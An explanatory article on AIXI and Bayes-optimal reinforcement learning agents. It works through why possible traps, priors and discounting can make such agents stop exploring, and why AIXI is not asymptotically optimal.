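# Why AIXI and other Bayesian agents may stop exploring when traps are possible

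## What are AIXI, the Legg-Hutter setting and a trap?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that chooses actions in a world it does not know beforehand. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the simple ones, with the decision theory rule of taking the action with the highest expected payoff. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but researchers use it as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses it as the endpoint of its scale of future AI systems.

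AIXI may not end up acting well, even though it has unlimited computing power and a sound way of learning from evidence. If it assigns enough probability to an action leading to permanent disaster, it avoids the action. If trying the action is the only way to find out that the danger isn't real, AIXI may avoid it forever. Stating this exactly requires some definitions.

### The agent and its environment

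The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history, written $h$ below, is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that uses the history to pick the next action or to assign a probability to each action. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken.

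*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a robot as an example of an agent. Its actions are motor movements and network messages, its observations are camera and sensor data, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects the agent only through its observations and rewards (percepts).

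*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a simple example called the Two Coins Game. The player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The action is the guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is the number of heads, and the reward is one dollar or zero. After two rounds, the history might be: guessed 1, saw one head, won $1; guessed 1, saw two heads, won $0. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time and the other two results a quarter of the time each, and these probabilities fully describe the environment. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and no policy does better with fair coins. Another policy, which uses the history, is to guess whichever number has come up most often.

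### Value and discounting

The agent aims to earn reward, but which strategy earns more can depend on how long the agent runs. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning an average of 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps, the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 steps, the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

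Discounting settles the comparison by giving each step a weight that shrinks with distance. The usual scheme is geometric: a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its size, for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts for about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps away for just over 0.004. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after history $h$, is its expected discounted future reward:

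$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h\right]$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the weight of step $k$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of all weights from step $t$ onwards. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means full reward at every step from now on. The optimal value, $V^*_{\nu}(h)$, is the highest value any policy can reach from history $h$. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, always guessing 1 has value 0.5, which is optimal.

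Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on the discount. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the quick agent's policy has value 0.9 and the explorer's only about 0.21, because the good years come so late that they are heavily discounted. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the explorer's policy has value about 0.94, which is higher than the quick agent's.

An agent's effective horizon measures its patience. It is the number of steps ahead that carry all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the horizon is 59 steps. *Universal Intelligence* uses a rougher figure, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives 20. Geometric discounting keeps the horizon constant throughout the agent's life, but other schemes let it grow. If step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Legg and Hutter find this appealing because people of age $k$ seldom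 plan for more than the next $k$ years.

### The mixture and the Bayes-optimal policy

If the agent knew its environment, finding the best policy would be a matter of computation alone. A Bayesian agent that does not know it starts from a list of candidate environments and gives each a positive weight, its credence that this candidate is the true one. The weighted average of the candidates' predictions is the mixture, written $\xi$:

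$$\xi(e_t \mid h a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e_t \mid h a_t)$$

After each percept, the agent updates the weights by Bayes's rule. It multiplies the weight of each candidate $\nu$ by $\nu(e_t \mid h a_t)/\xi(e_t \mid h a_t)$, where $\xi$ is the mixture (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and its weight falls permanently to zero if it gave the percept probability zero.

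Suppose the player of the Two Coins Game gives weight 0.8 to the hypothesis that both coins are fair and weight 0.2 to the hypothesis that each coin lands heads nine times in ten. The mixture then gives two heads a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.362 and one head a probability of 0.436, so the player should guess 1. The coins show two heads. The weight of fair coins falls to 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.362, about 0.55, and the weight of biased coins rises to about 0.45. For the next toss, the mixture gives two heads a probability of about 0.50 and one head about 0.36, so the player should now guess 2, even though fair coins are still the more likely hypothesis.

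The Bayes-optimal policy is the policy with the highest value in the mixture. One can find it, in principle, by working through a tree of possible futures. With geometric discounting the calculation at each branch is

$$V^*_{\xi}(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,V^*_{\xi}(hae)\bigr]$$

where $r$ is the reward contained in the percept $e$. For every action the agent averages over the percepts that might follow, and for each of those it works out the best continuation, using the weights it would have by then. What an action would teach the agent is therefore already part of the sum. A Bayes-optimal agent does give up reward now for information when the information is likely enough to pay, and it needs no separate instruction to be curious.

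Nothing in the definition refers to the true environment. "Bayes-optimal" means best by the agent's own lights, given its starting weights and the evidence so far. Leike gives an identity that makes the dependence on the weights visible: the value of a policy in the mixture equals the average of its values in the separate environments, each counted by its current weight,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h).$$

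Since values lie between 0 and 1, a candidate environment can shift this average by at most its weight. A weight of 0.01 limits the shift to 0.01, while a weight of 0.5 allows a shift of up to 0.5, even if the candidate is nothing like the real environment.

### AIXI

The player with two hypotheses about the coins was in trouble if both were wrong. AIXI avoids this problem by considering a much larger set of hypotheses. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. The agent is universal because the mixture includes all computable environments, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program can work out. (The exact class in Hutter's theory is a little wider and includes environments that may come to an end.) If the true environment is computable, it therefore has some weight from the start. Leike considers computability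 a weak assumption because the current theories of physics are computable.

An infinite list cannot have equal weights, so AIXI weights the environments by simplicity. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, $K$: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A typical random string of the same length has a very high one, since hardly any program for it is shorter than the string. An environment $\nu$ gets the weight

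$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

so that each extra bit of program halves the weight, and an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its credence. Legg and Hutter justify the formula as a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle that among explanations that fit the data one should prefer the simplest.

AIXI is uncomputable. No program can find $K$ for every input, and even if $K$ were known, the tree of possible futures would be far too large to search. Leike proved the stronger result that no algorithm can produce AIXI's policy even as the limit of an endless series of improving guesses. However, for any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$, there are algorithms that can produce, in this limiting sense, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's. AIXI is still useful for studying exploration because when it doesn't explore, the cause isn't a shortage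 of computing time. This lets us study the effect of an agent's beliefs separately from the effect of its computational limits.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI research, and condensed them into one: the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a number. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

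$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where the sum runs over computable environments and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the value of the policy at the start, before anything has happened. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would get a very low score, because it has high value only in the environment of chess, which makes up a tiny part of the total weight. A simple program that keeps statistics on which actions have paid off would outscore it.

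Legg and Hutter's original score does not discount rewards. It includes only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how much early and late rewards matter. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) restates the score with discounted value. The score is then a sum of the policy's values in these environments, each weighted by $2^{-K}$, which by the identity above equals the policy's value in AIXI's mixture. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value in that mixture, so it has the highest possible score.

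This follows from how AIXI and the score are defined, not from any fact about learning. It holds only if the agent and the score use the same reference machine, since a different machine assigns different weights to environments. AIXI's average is the highest, but Genewein and colleagues point out that it does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Researchers once conjectured that it would at least eventually act optimally in each computable environment, a property called asymptotic optimality, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists this among the hopes that turned out to be false in general.

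### Heaven, hell and traps

In some environments, no agent can be sure of doing well without knowing the environment beforehand. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a simple example called HeavenHell. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and there are two possible environments. In one, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever if it takes action 1 first, and a reward of 0 at every step if it takes action 0 first. In the other, these rewards are swapped. The agent's later actions make no difference.

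An agent that knows which environment it faces can easily choose the right action. If it doesn't know, either first action could make it lose all future reward, because each is wrong in one of the two environments. Tossing a coin gives an expected value of one half in both environments, but any particular run still ends in heaven or hell.

After the first reward, Hutter's agent, if it considers only these two environments, knows with certainty which one it is in and can predict every future reward, but it cannot use this knowledge. In the Two Coins Game, by contrast, a player who guesses wrong loses one round and can apply the lesson in the next. Hutter thought it unfair to blame an agent for a loss it could not have avoided, and suggested counting the first move as a single wrong decision instead of holding the agent responsible for all the reward it lost afterwards.

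A trap is a situation in which future value is low and no later action can raise it. Hell is the extreme case. In symbols, $h$ is a trap in environment $\mu$ if the optimal value $V^*_{\mu}$ is low after $h$ and remains low after every possible continuation of $h$. The definition uses the optimal value so that whether something is a trap depends on the environment and not on the agent's policy. An agent that earns little because it plays badly is not in a trap, since a better policy would earn more. An irreversible step is not always a trap either, since heaven is also permanent but has high value.

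An action can be safe many times and then lead into a trap, with no warning in the earlier evidence. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Yes wins the note and No loses it. After twelve rounds any sensible player has settled on Yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who answers Yes in the thirteenth. Legg and Hutter use the example to distinguish intelligence from success, and maintain that Yes was still the intelligent answer.

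### Why the setting contains traps

Most reinforcement learning theory rules such things out by assumption. It commonly assumes that the environment is Markov, which means that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. It often also assumes ergodicity, which means roughly that the agent can recover from any mistake. Much practical work is episodic, meaning that the task ends and then restarts. Leike notes that an agent that loses an Atari video game just starts the same game again, so it has little reason for caution, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may be unable to learn from the experience.

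Aslanides and colleagues describe their field as one that drops the assumptions that the environment is Markov and ergodic and that the agent can see its full state. The real world has hidden facts and irreversible accidents, so a theory of agents that can cope with any environment should not exclude them. The Markov property provides states to which an agent can return, and the standard algorithms rely on visiting each state many times. Without it, only the whole history fully describes the agent's situation, and because the history grows at every step, the agent is never in quite the same situation twice. Ergodicity rules out traps. HeavenHell is a Markov environment with very few states, but it is not ergodic because it has no way back.

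The class of all computable environments contains every kind of trap that can be programmed, and traps are easy to program. "If the first action is 0, give reward 0 forever" is a very short program, and on any ordinary reference machine AIXI's simplicity weighting gives short programs considerable credence. A variant in which a particular action at step 500 triggers the trap needs only a few more bits. AIXI therefore starts by giving real weight to many environments that contain traps, even if its actual environment has none.

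### On-policy and off-policy

Whether experience can correct such beliefs depends on which actions the agent takes. Knowledge about the actions it takes is called on-policy, and knowledge about the actions it doesn't take is called off-policy. Leike and Hutter state that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but in general not the value of the alternatives. This problem doesn't arise in the Two Coins Game, because the player sees the coins after any guess, so a player who always guesses 1 still learns how often 2 would have won. It would arise if the coins were covered, so that the player learned only what the guess paid, and the house set a separate chance of winning for each of the three guesses. A player who always guessed 1 would then learn the odds on 1 to any desired precision, but could stay wrong about the odds on 2 forever.

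## How does the possibility of a trap stop a Bayesian agent from exploring?

The player with covered coins can find out the odds on 2 by guessing 2 for a while and losing some rounds. An agent that suspects a trap risks much more, because after a single try it might lose everything it would have earned from then on. A small decision problem shows how much this difference matters.

### One known action and one untried action

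An agent has two actions. It has taken the first many times and knows that it gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. It has never taken the second. It assigns credence $q$ to the hypothesis that the second action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and credence $1-q$ to the hypothesis that the action fails. One try would reveal which hypothesis is true.

Suppose failure is a trap, with reward 0 at every later step whatever the agent does. Staying with the known action has value 0.5. Trying the new one has value $q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0 = q$, so the agent tries it only if $q$ is above 0.5. The discount factor $\gamma$ doesn't affect the comparison because every outcome lasts forever, so a patient agent is as reluctant as an impatient one. Postponing the try doesn't help either, because a plan to stay for $n$ steps and then try has value $(1-\gamma^n) \times 0.5 + \gamma^n q$, which lies between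 0.5 and $q$.

Now suppose that failure costs only one step. The agent gets 0 once and then goes back to the known action. Trying has value $q + (1-q) \times 0.5\gamma$, which is above 0.5 when

$$q > \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

This threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more patient:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Credence needed if failure costs one step | Credence needed if failure is a trap |
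|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.5 |

An agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next reward, so it treats the two kinds of failure alike. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the trap raises the credence the agent needs before it will try by a factor of about fifty.

The difference comes entirely from the term $(1-q) \times 0.5\gamma$, which is the value of being able to go back. After a harmless failure, the agent can use what it has learned and return to the old action, but once in the trap it can't, like Hutter's agent in hell.

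A long temporary setback can deter exploration almost as much as a permanent one. If failure sets the agent back $n$ steps, the threshold becomes $(1-\gamma^n)/(2-\gamma^n)$. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ has an effective horizon of 59 steps. If failure sets it back that long, it needs a credence of about 0.488 that exploring will succeed, compared with 0.5 when failure is permanent. Such long detours are easy to construct. Leike's thesis includes a class of environments in which the agent must explore for a whole effective horizon before it can tell whether there is anything to find.

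### Gains, wasted steps and traps together

An agent will usually be unsure what failure would look like. Let it give credence $g$ to a good outcome (reward 1 for ever), $h$ to a harmless one (reward 0 for one step, then back to the safe action) and $t$ to a trap (reward 0 for ever), with $g + h + t = 1$. Let the safe action pay $s$ per step instead of 0.5. Trying has value $g + h\gamma s$ and staying has value $s$. Since the three credences add up to 1, we can write $s$ as $s(g+h+t)$, and trying is then better when

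$$g(1-s) > t\,s + h\,s\,(1-\gamma).$$

On the left is the possible gain, $1-s$, times the credence in it. On the right are the loss from a trap, $s$, times its credence, and the cost of one wasted step times the credence in a harmless failure. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the cost of the wasted step disappears and the loss from the trap stays at full size. A very patient agent therefore explores when

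$$g(1-s) > t\,s.$$

If the safe action yields a reward of 0.5, the agent explores when it thinks a gain is more likely than a trap. If the safe action yields 0.9, the agent has 0.1 to gain and 0.9 to lose, so its credence in a gain, $g$, must be more than nine times its credence in a trap, $t$. A one per cent credence in a trap then stops it from exploring unless its credence in a gain exceeds nine per cent, even if it is 90% sure that nothing much would happen. If the safe action yields only 0.1, the agent will accept a nine per cent risk of a trap for a slightly more than one per cent chance of a gain.

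These figures are for an agent of nearly unlimited patience. With $s = 0.9$ and no credence in a trap, the agent needs $g$ above about 0.083 to explore at $\gamma = 0.99$, and above about 0.009 at $\gamma = 0.999$. With one per cent credence in a trap, it needs about 0.164 and 0.098. More patience lowers this threshold, but never below 0.09.

So an agent that is doing well has more reason to avoid the unfamiliar than one that is doing badly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses this effect deliberately. Its agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large negative reward, $-L$. Once the agent has learned to expect ordinary rewards, it avoids anything new that might lead to $-L$, because it has so little left to gain. If $L = 99$ and rewards are rescaled from the range $-99$ to 1 to the range 0 to 1, an agent that currently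 gets zero reward has $s = 0.99$. If that agent has one per cent credence in a trap that gives $-99$ forever, no credence in a gain is high enough to make it explore.

### Why the evidence never arrives

The agent's starting credences have a lasting effect because experience may never correct them. In the first version of the problem, where failure is a trap, an agent with $q = 0.4$ stays with the known action and receives 0.5. This reward has probability 1 under both the hypothesis that the new action is good and the hypothesis that it is a trap. Bayes's rule therefore leaves both weights unchanged, and $q$ is still 0.4 after a million steps.

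Noise in the safe action's reward makes no difference. If the action gave a reward of 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, the agent could see a long lucky run, but the run would be equally improbable under both hypotheses, so it would not change their weights.

In exploration blocking, the agent keeps refusing an action because of a belief that only taking the action could correct. This requires that the agent's credences make refusal the better choice, and that the competing hypotheses predict the same observations for as long as the agent refuses.

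Other evidence can change the agent's credence in a trap if its hypotheses assign that evidence different probabilities. For example, if warning signs are more common near traps, reading one will change the agent's credence. But AIXI considers all computable environments, and for any environment in which the new action is safe, there is another that gives the same percepts, including the sign, until the agent takes the action, and then gives reward 0 forever. Until the agent takes the action, its observations can raise or lower the weights of both environments but cannot change their ratio. Leike uses such pairs to construct the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI expects permanent punishment for leaving one chosen policy.

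Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as exploring where it expects exploration to be useful and stopping once it is certain enough about its environment. An agent can also avoid exploring while it is still uncertain. With $q = 0.4$, it is close to maximally unsure whether the new action is good, and it never starts exploring.

The agent does learn the value of its own policy. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, points out that the agent can predict this value accurately without its model of the environment approaching the truth. He proposes a measure of how much exploration an agent still has to do, called exploration potential. Each environment the agent considers has a best policy, whose true value there may differ from the value the agent currently expects from it. Exploration potential is the average size of this gap, weighted by the agent's credences. In the example, trying the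 new action is best in the good environment, where it has value 1, but the agent expects only 0.4 from it. Staying is best in the trap environment, and the agent values it correctly at 0.5. The exploration potential is therefore the agent's credence in the good environment times the gap there, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It remains 0.24 for as long as the agent stays, although all the agent's predictions about its rewards come true.

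Economists have studied the same lack of evidence in sellers who do not know the demand for a product. In an example from *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), a customer who sees price $p$ buys with probability $1.4 - 0.9p$ under one hypothesis and $0.8 - 0.3p$ under the other. At a price of 1, both hypotheses give a probability of 0.5, so seeing a sale or a refusal does not help the seller tell which hypothesis is true. Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative.

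A seller can end up at this price without trying to avoid information. If the seller gives the second hypothesis a weight of two thirds, a price of 1 maximises expected revenue from the next customer. A seller who looks no further ahead charges 1, keeps the same weights, and charges 1 again. The revenue is 0.5 per customer, whereas the best price would bring in about 0.544 under the first hypothesis (at a price of 0.78) and 0.533 under the second (at 1.33). By contrast, Harrison and colleagues proved that a seller who always picks prices at which the two hypotheses differ by some fixed margin finds the truth exponentially fast.

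### Exploration can stop without a trap

The seller faces no trap, since a bad price loses at most one sale. But a seller who considers only the next customer ignores the value of information. A Bayes-optimal agent takes that value fully into account and can still stop exploring, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show with a worked example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

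The agent in this example has a safe action that always pays 0.5 and a second action that may start to pay at some point. In environment $\nu_i$, the second action pays 0 before step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ on. In environment $\nu_\infty$, it never pays. The agent gives $\nu_\infty$ a weight of 1/2 and each $\nu_i$ a weight of $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$, so later starting points are less likely. Its discount factor is 0.9. With each failed try, the agent loses the safe reward of 0.5 for one step.

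At step 0, the agent assigns probability 1/4 to the second action already giving the higher reward. Trying that action once, and returning permanently to the safe action if it fails, has value 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Never trying it has value 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent must explore early.

Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every environment in which the action would have started to give a reward of 1 by then. Environments with later starting points now have a total weight of 1/103, and $\nu_\infty$ has the other 102/103. Even if the next try were certain to find any gain that exists, its value would be at most 1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.45, or about 0.455. The agent therefore returns to the safe action. That action is equally likely to give 0.5 under all the remaining hypotheses, so the agent's credences don't change and it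 never tries the second action again. If the true environment is $\nu_{200}$, the second action gives 1 from step 200 on, but the agent keeps receiving 0.5.

The threshold in this example is the one for harmless failure, 0.091, and the credence of 1/103 is far below it. Even a failure at step 9 would put the credence below the threshold, at 1/12. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold would be 1/101, and the failure would have to come at step 99 or later for this argument to rule out another try. Greater patience therefore postpones the end of exploration here, but it makes no difference in the problem with a trap.

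Leike reports that the AI researcher Laurent Orseau calls this behaviour the "good enough effect". The agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that exploring further is not worthwhile.

The result is much older than AIXI. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller choosing between prices as a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Economists and statisticians call this a bandit problem and each machine an arm. According to Harrison and colleagues, Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy may still never learn the true demand. Later work calls this incomplete learning.

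Bad luck can make a Bayesian gambler abandon the better arm. Suppose one arm pays 1 half of the time, and the gambler knows this. The other pays 1 either three quarters or one quarter of the time, and the gambler considers both equally likely at first. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the gambler should start with the unknown arm, since its expected reward is also 0.5 and playing it provides information. Each loss divides the odds that it is the better arm by three, so three losses in a row lower the credence from 1/2 to 1/28. The gambler should then leave the arm for good, even if one more play would reveal the whole truth about it. If the unknown arm is the better one, its first three plays all lose with probability 1/64, so a gambler who makes no mistake abandons it forever with at least that probability.

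The safe choice can also be inherently uninformative. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) restates Rothschild's problem for two customers who arrive one after the other. Each values the product at 1 with the same probability $\lambda$, and otherwise at a lower amount $\nu$. The seller knows $\nu$ but not $\lambda$. A price of $\nu$ always produces a sale, so it teaches the seller nothing about $\lambda$. If the seller initially considers all values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, a price of 1 has an expected revenue of 0.5 from the first customer. The seller still tries it when $\nu$ is slightly above 0.5, because the first customer's response helps predict the second's. Once $\nu$ exceeds 5/9, the certain sale is worth more than the information, and the seller charges $\nu$ both times.

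Incomplete learning in bandits depends on discounting. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended Rothschild's result to discounted problems with many arms. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, notes that F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding optimal rule learns completely when there is no discounting. This fits the thresholds above. An agent that weighs the distant future as heavily as the present can always give up one more round to explore, but only because a bandit has no traps and playing a bad arm wastes just that round.

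Discounting does not always prevent complete learning, either. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a broad class of discounted problems in which an agent can give up reward now for information. They found that the agent's beliefs always converge, but not necessarily to the truth, and that in some cases the optimal policy does lead to complete learning. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, report that whether the agent eventually finds the best action depends heavily on local properties of the payoff function, such as smoothness. These properties determine what the agent can learn from a small change in its action.

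### Why the refusal is rational

The agent with $q = 0.4$ expects 0.4 from trying the new action and 0.5 from staying, so it stays. The 0.4 already includes everything it would earn after finding out that the action is good. Trying the action out of curiosity would mean choosing what it expects to be worse. Reminding the agent that it might be mistaken wouldn't help, because its credence of 0.4 in the good hypothesis already accounts for that. If the action is in fact good, the agent forgoes half of its possible reward forever by staying.

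The agent can even foresee that it will never find out. Cohen and colleagues write that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something enormous. Most people would agree with his decision. Cohen and colleagues also call it "reasonable behavior" when AIXI stops exploring because of the risk, given their theorem that agents which explore enough to become optimal in every computable environment tend to come to harm.

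The flying example is persuasive because we have good reasons to expect a fall. But $g$, $h$ and $t$ are inputs to the calculation, which works the same way if the fear has no basis. A prior can also err in the other direction, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that whether AIXI avoids traps or walks into them depends on its prior. Imagine a second agent in the same environment, with the same history, whose $q$ is 0.6. It tries the new action, which is as rational as the first agent's refusal. The second agent then earns 1 forever if the action is good and 0 if it is a trap, while the first earns 0.5 either way. The second agent learns at once whether the action is a trap, but the first agent's $q$ stays at 0.4.

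## Does AIXI eventually learn to act optimally?

Solomonoff's theory of prediction led Hutter to hope that AIXI would correct its mistakes in the long run. In that theory, a predictor whose mixture includes the true source of the data makes only a limited total error, however long it runs. AIXI learns from the same kind of mixture, which Hutter took as a sign that it could behave optimally in any computable environment. But a predictor sees the next item of data whatever it predicted, whereas an agent's actions affect both what it sees and what reward it can still get. No agent can have a similar limit on its losses, as Hutter acknowledged, because in HeavenHell one wrong move loses all future reward.

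A more modest aim is for the agent to eventually do as well as any agent could from the situation it has reached, even if it makes mistakes at first. Hutter conjectured that AIXI achieves this in every computable environment, but in 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it does not.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this aim. Let $h_{<t}$ be the history before step $t$. The shortfall of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is the gap between the best achievable value and the policy's own value:

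$$\Delta^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class, its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall does:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Delta^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

In both definitions, the history is the one that $\pi$ itself produces by acting in $\mu$.

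Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5, but at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on it takes a useless action that gives 0. Its shortfall at each of these steps is at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the shortfall never converges to zero and the agent isn't strongly optimal. It is still weakly optimal, because the mistakes become so rare that the average shortfall goes to zero. In the first million steps it makes seven mistakes, each adding at most 0.5 to the total shortfall, so the average is at most 0.0000035. Every strongly optimal policy is also weakly optimal. Leike also defines optimality in mean, which requires the expected shortfall to go to zero and so allows serious mistakes as long as their probability vanishes.

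All these standards compare the agent with the best it could do from the history it has reached. An agent in hell therefore has a shortfall of zero, because no policy could do better there. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and consider it an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps. In the problem with one known action and one untried action, the agent with $q = 0.6$ tries the new action and then counts as optimal even if it lands in the trap. If the action is good, the agent with $q = 0.4$ has a permanent shortfall of 0.5 and so is not asymptotically optimal.

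Regret is the total reward lost compared with the best policy from the start, so it does include the loss from the disaster. Leike notes that in HeavenHell, whichever action the agent takes first, its regret after $m$ steps is $m$ in one of the two environments.

### What AIXI does learn

AIXI meets part of the requirement, because it learns the value of its own policy. If the true environment $\mu$ has positive weight in the mixture, then for any policy $\pi$ that acts in $\mu$,

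$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1. This is on-policy convergence: the value that the agent expects from its policy approaches the value the policy really has. Hutter proved an earlier version in which the gap closes on average, and Leike strengthened it to probability 1.

The reason is easiest to see in a deterministic environment. Suppose the shortest program for $\mu$ has 100 bits, so its starting weight is $2^{-100}$. The mixture must assign the actual sequence of percepts a probability of at least $2^{-100}$, because $\mu$ alone contributes that much. This probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture assigned to each percept in turn. Each percept assigned a probability of one half or less at least halves the product, so the agent can encounter at most 100 such percepts in its lifetime. The proof for random environments needs more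 mathematics, but it also relies on the fact that the mixture assigns any sequence of percepts at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability.

The argument applies only to percepts that the agent receives. An action the agent never takes produces no percepts, so the agent can hold a false belief about that action forever without being surprised, as with the covered coins.

The beliefs that keep AIXI from a better policy must be too pessimistic. If it overrated an untried action enough to prefer it, it would take the action and discover the error, whereas underrating the action can keep it from ever trying it. For the agent with $q = 0.4$, on-policy convergence ensures that the 0.5 it expects from staying is accurate but does not correct the 0.4 it expects from the new action.

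### The self-optimising theorem

In 2002 Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy approaches optimal behaviour in some classes of environments. A policy is self-optimising in a class if its shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class on every infinite history, including histories that the policy would not have produced itself. Hutter showed that if at least one policy is self-optimising in a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too.

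The proof is short. By definition, the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_{\xi}$ has the highest average value over the candidate environments, so it also has the lowest average shortfall. For any other policy $\pi$ and any history $h$,

$$w(\mu \mid h)\,\Delta^{\pi^*_{\xi}}_{\mu}(h) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\Delta^{\pi^*_{\xi}}_{\nu}(h) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\Delta^{\pi}_{\nu}(h).$$

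If $\pi$ is self-optimising, the sum on the right goes to zero. The weight of the true environment $\mu$ does not go to zero, so the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in $\mu$ must. For example, if $\mu$ has weight 0.01 and the average shortfall of $\pi$ has fallen to 0.0001, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in $\mu$ is at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01. This holds even if the agent doesn't know which policy $\pi$ is or that it exists.

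According to Leike, the theorem has caused "great confusion" because Hutter's 2005 book was not explicit about where the histories come from. In Leike's more general version, some policy acts in $\mu$ and produces a history. If, on that history, other policies come close to optimal in every candidate environment, then so does the Bayes-optimal policy. So if a thorough explorer chose the actions for long enough, a Bayes-optimal agent that took over would know what to do, but it might not have explored as thoroughly itself. Leike considers and rejects the obvious remedy of exploring up to some step and then switching to the Bayes-optimal policy. The agent would have to switch once its value in the true environment was close enough to the optimum, and it can't check this without knowing the true environment.

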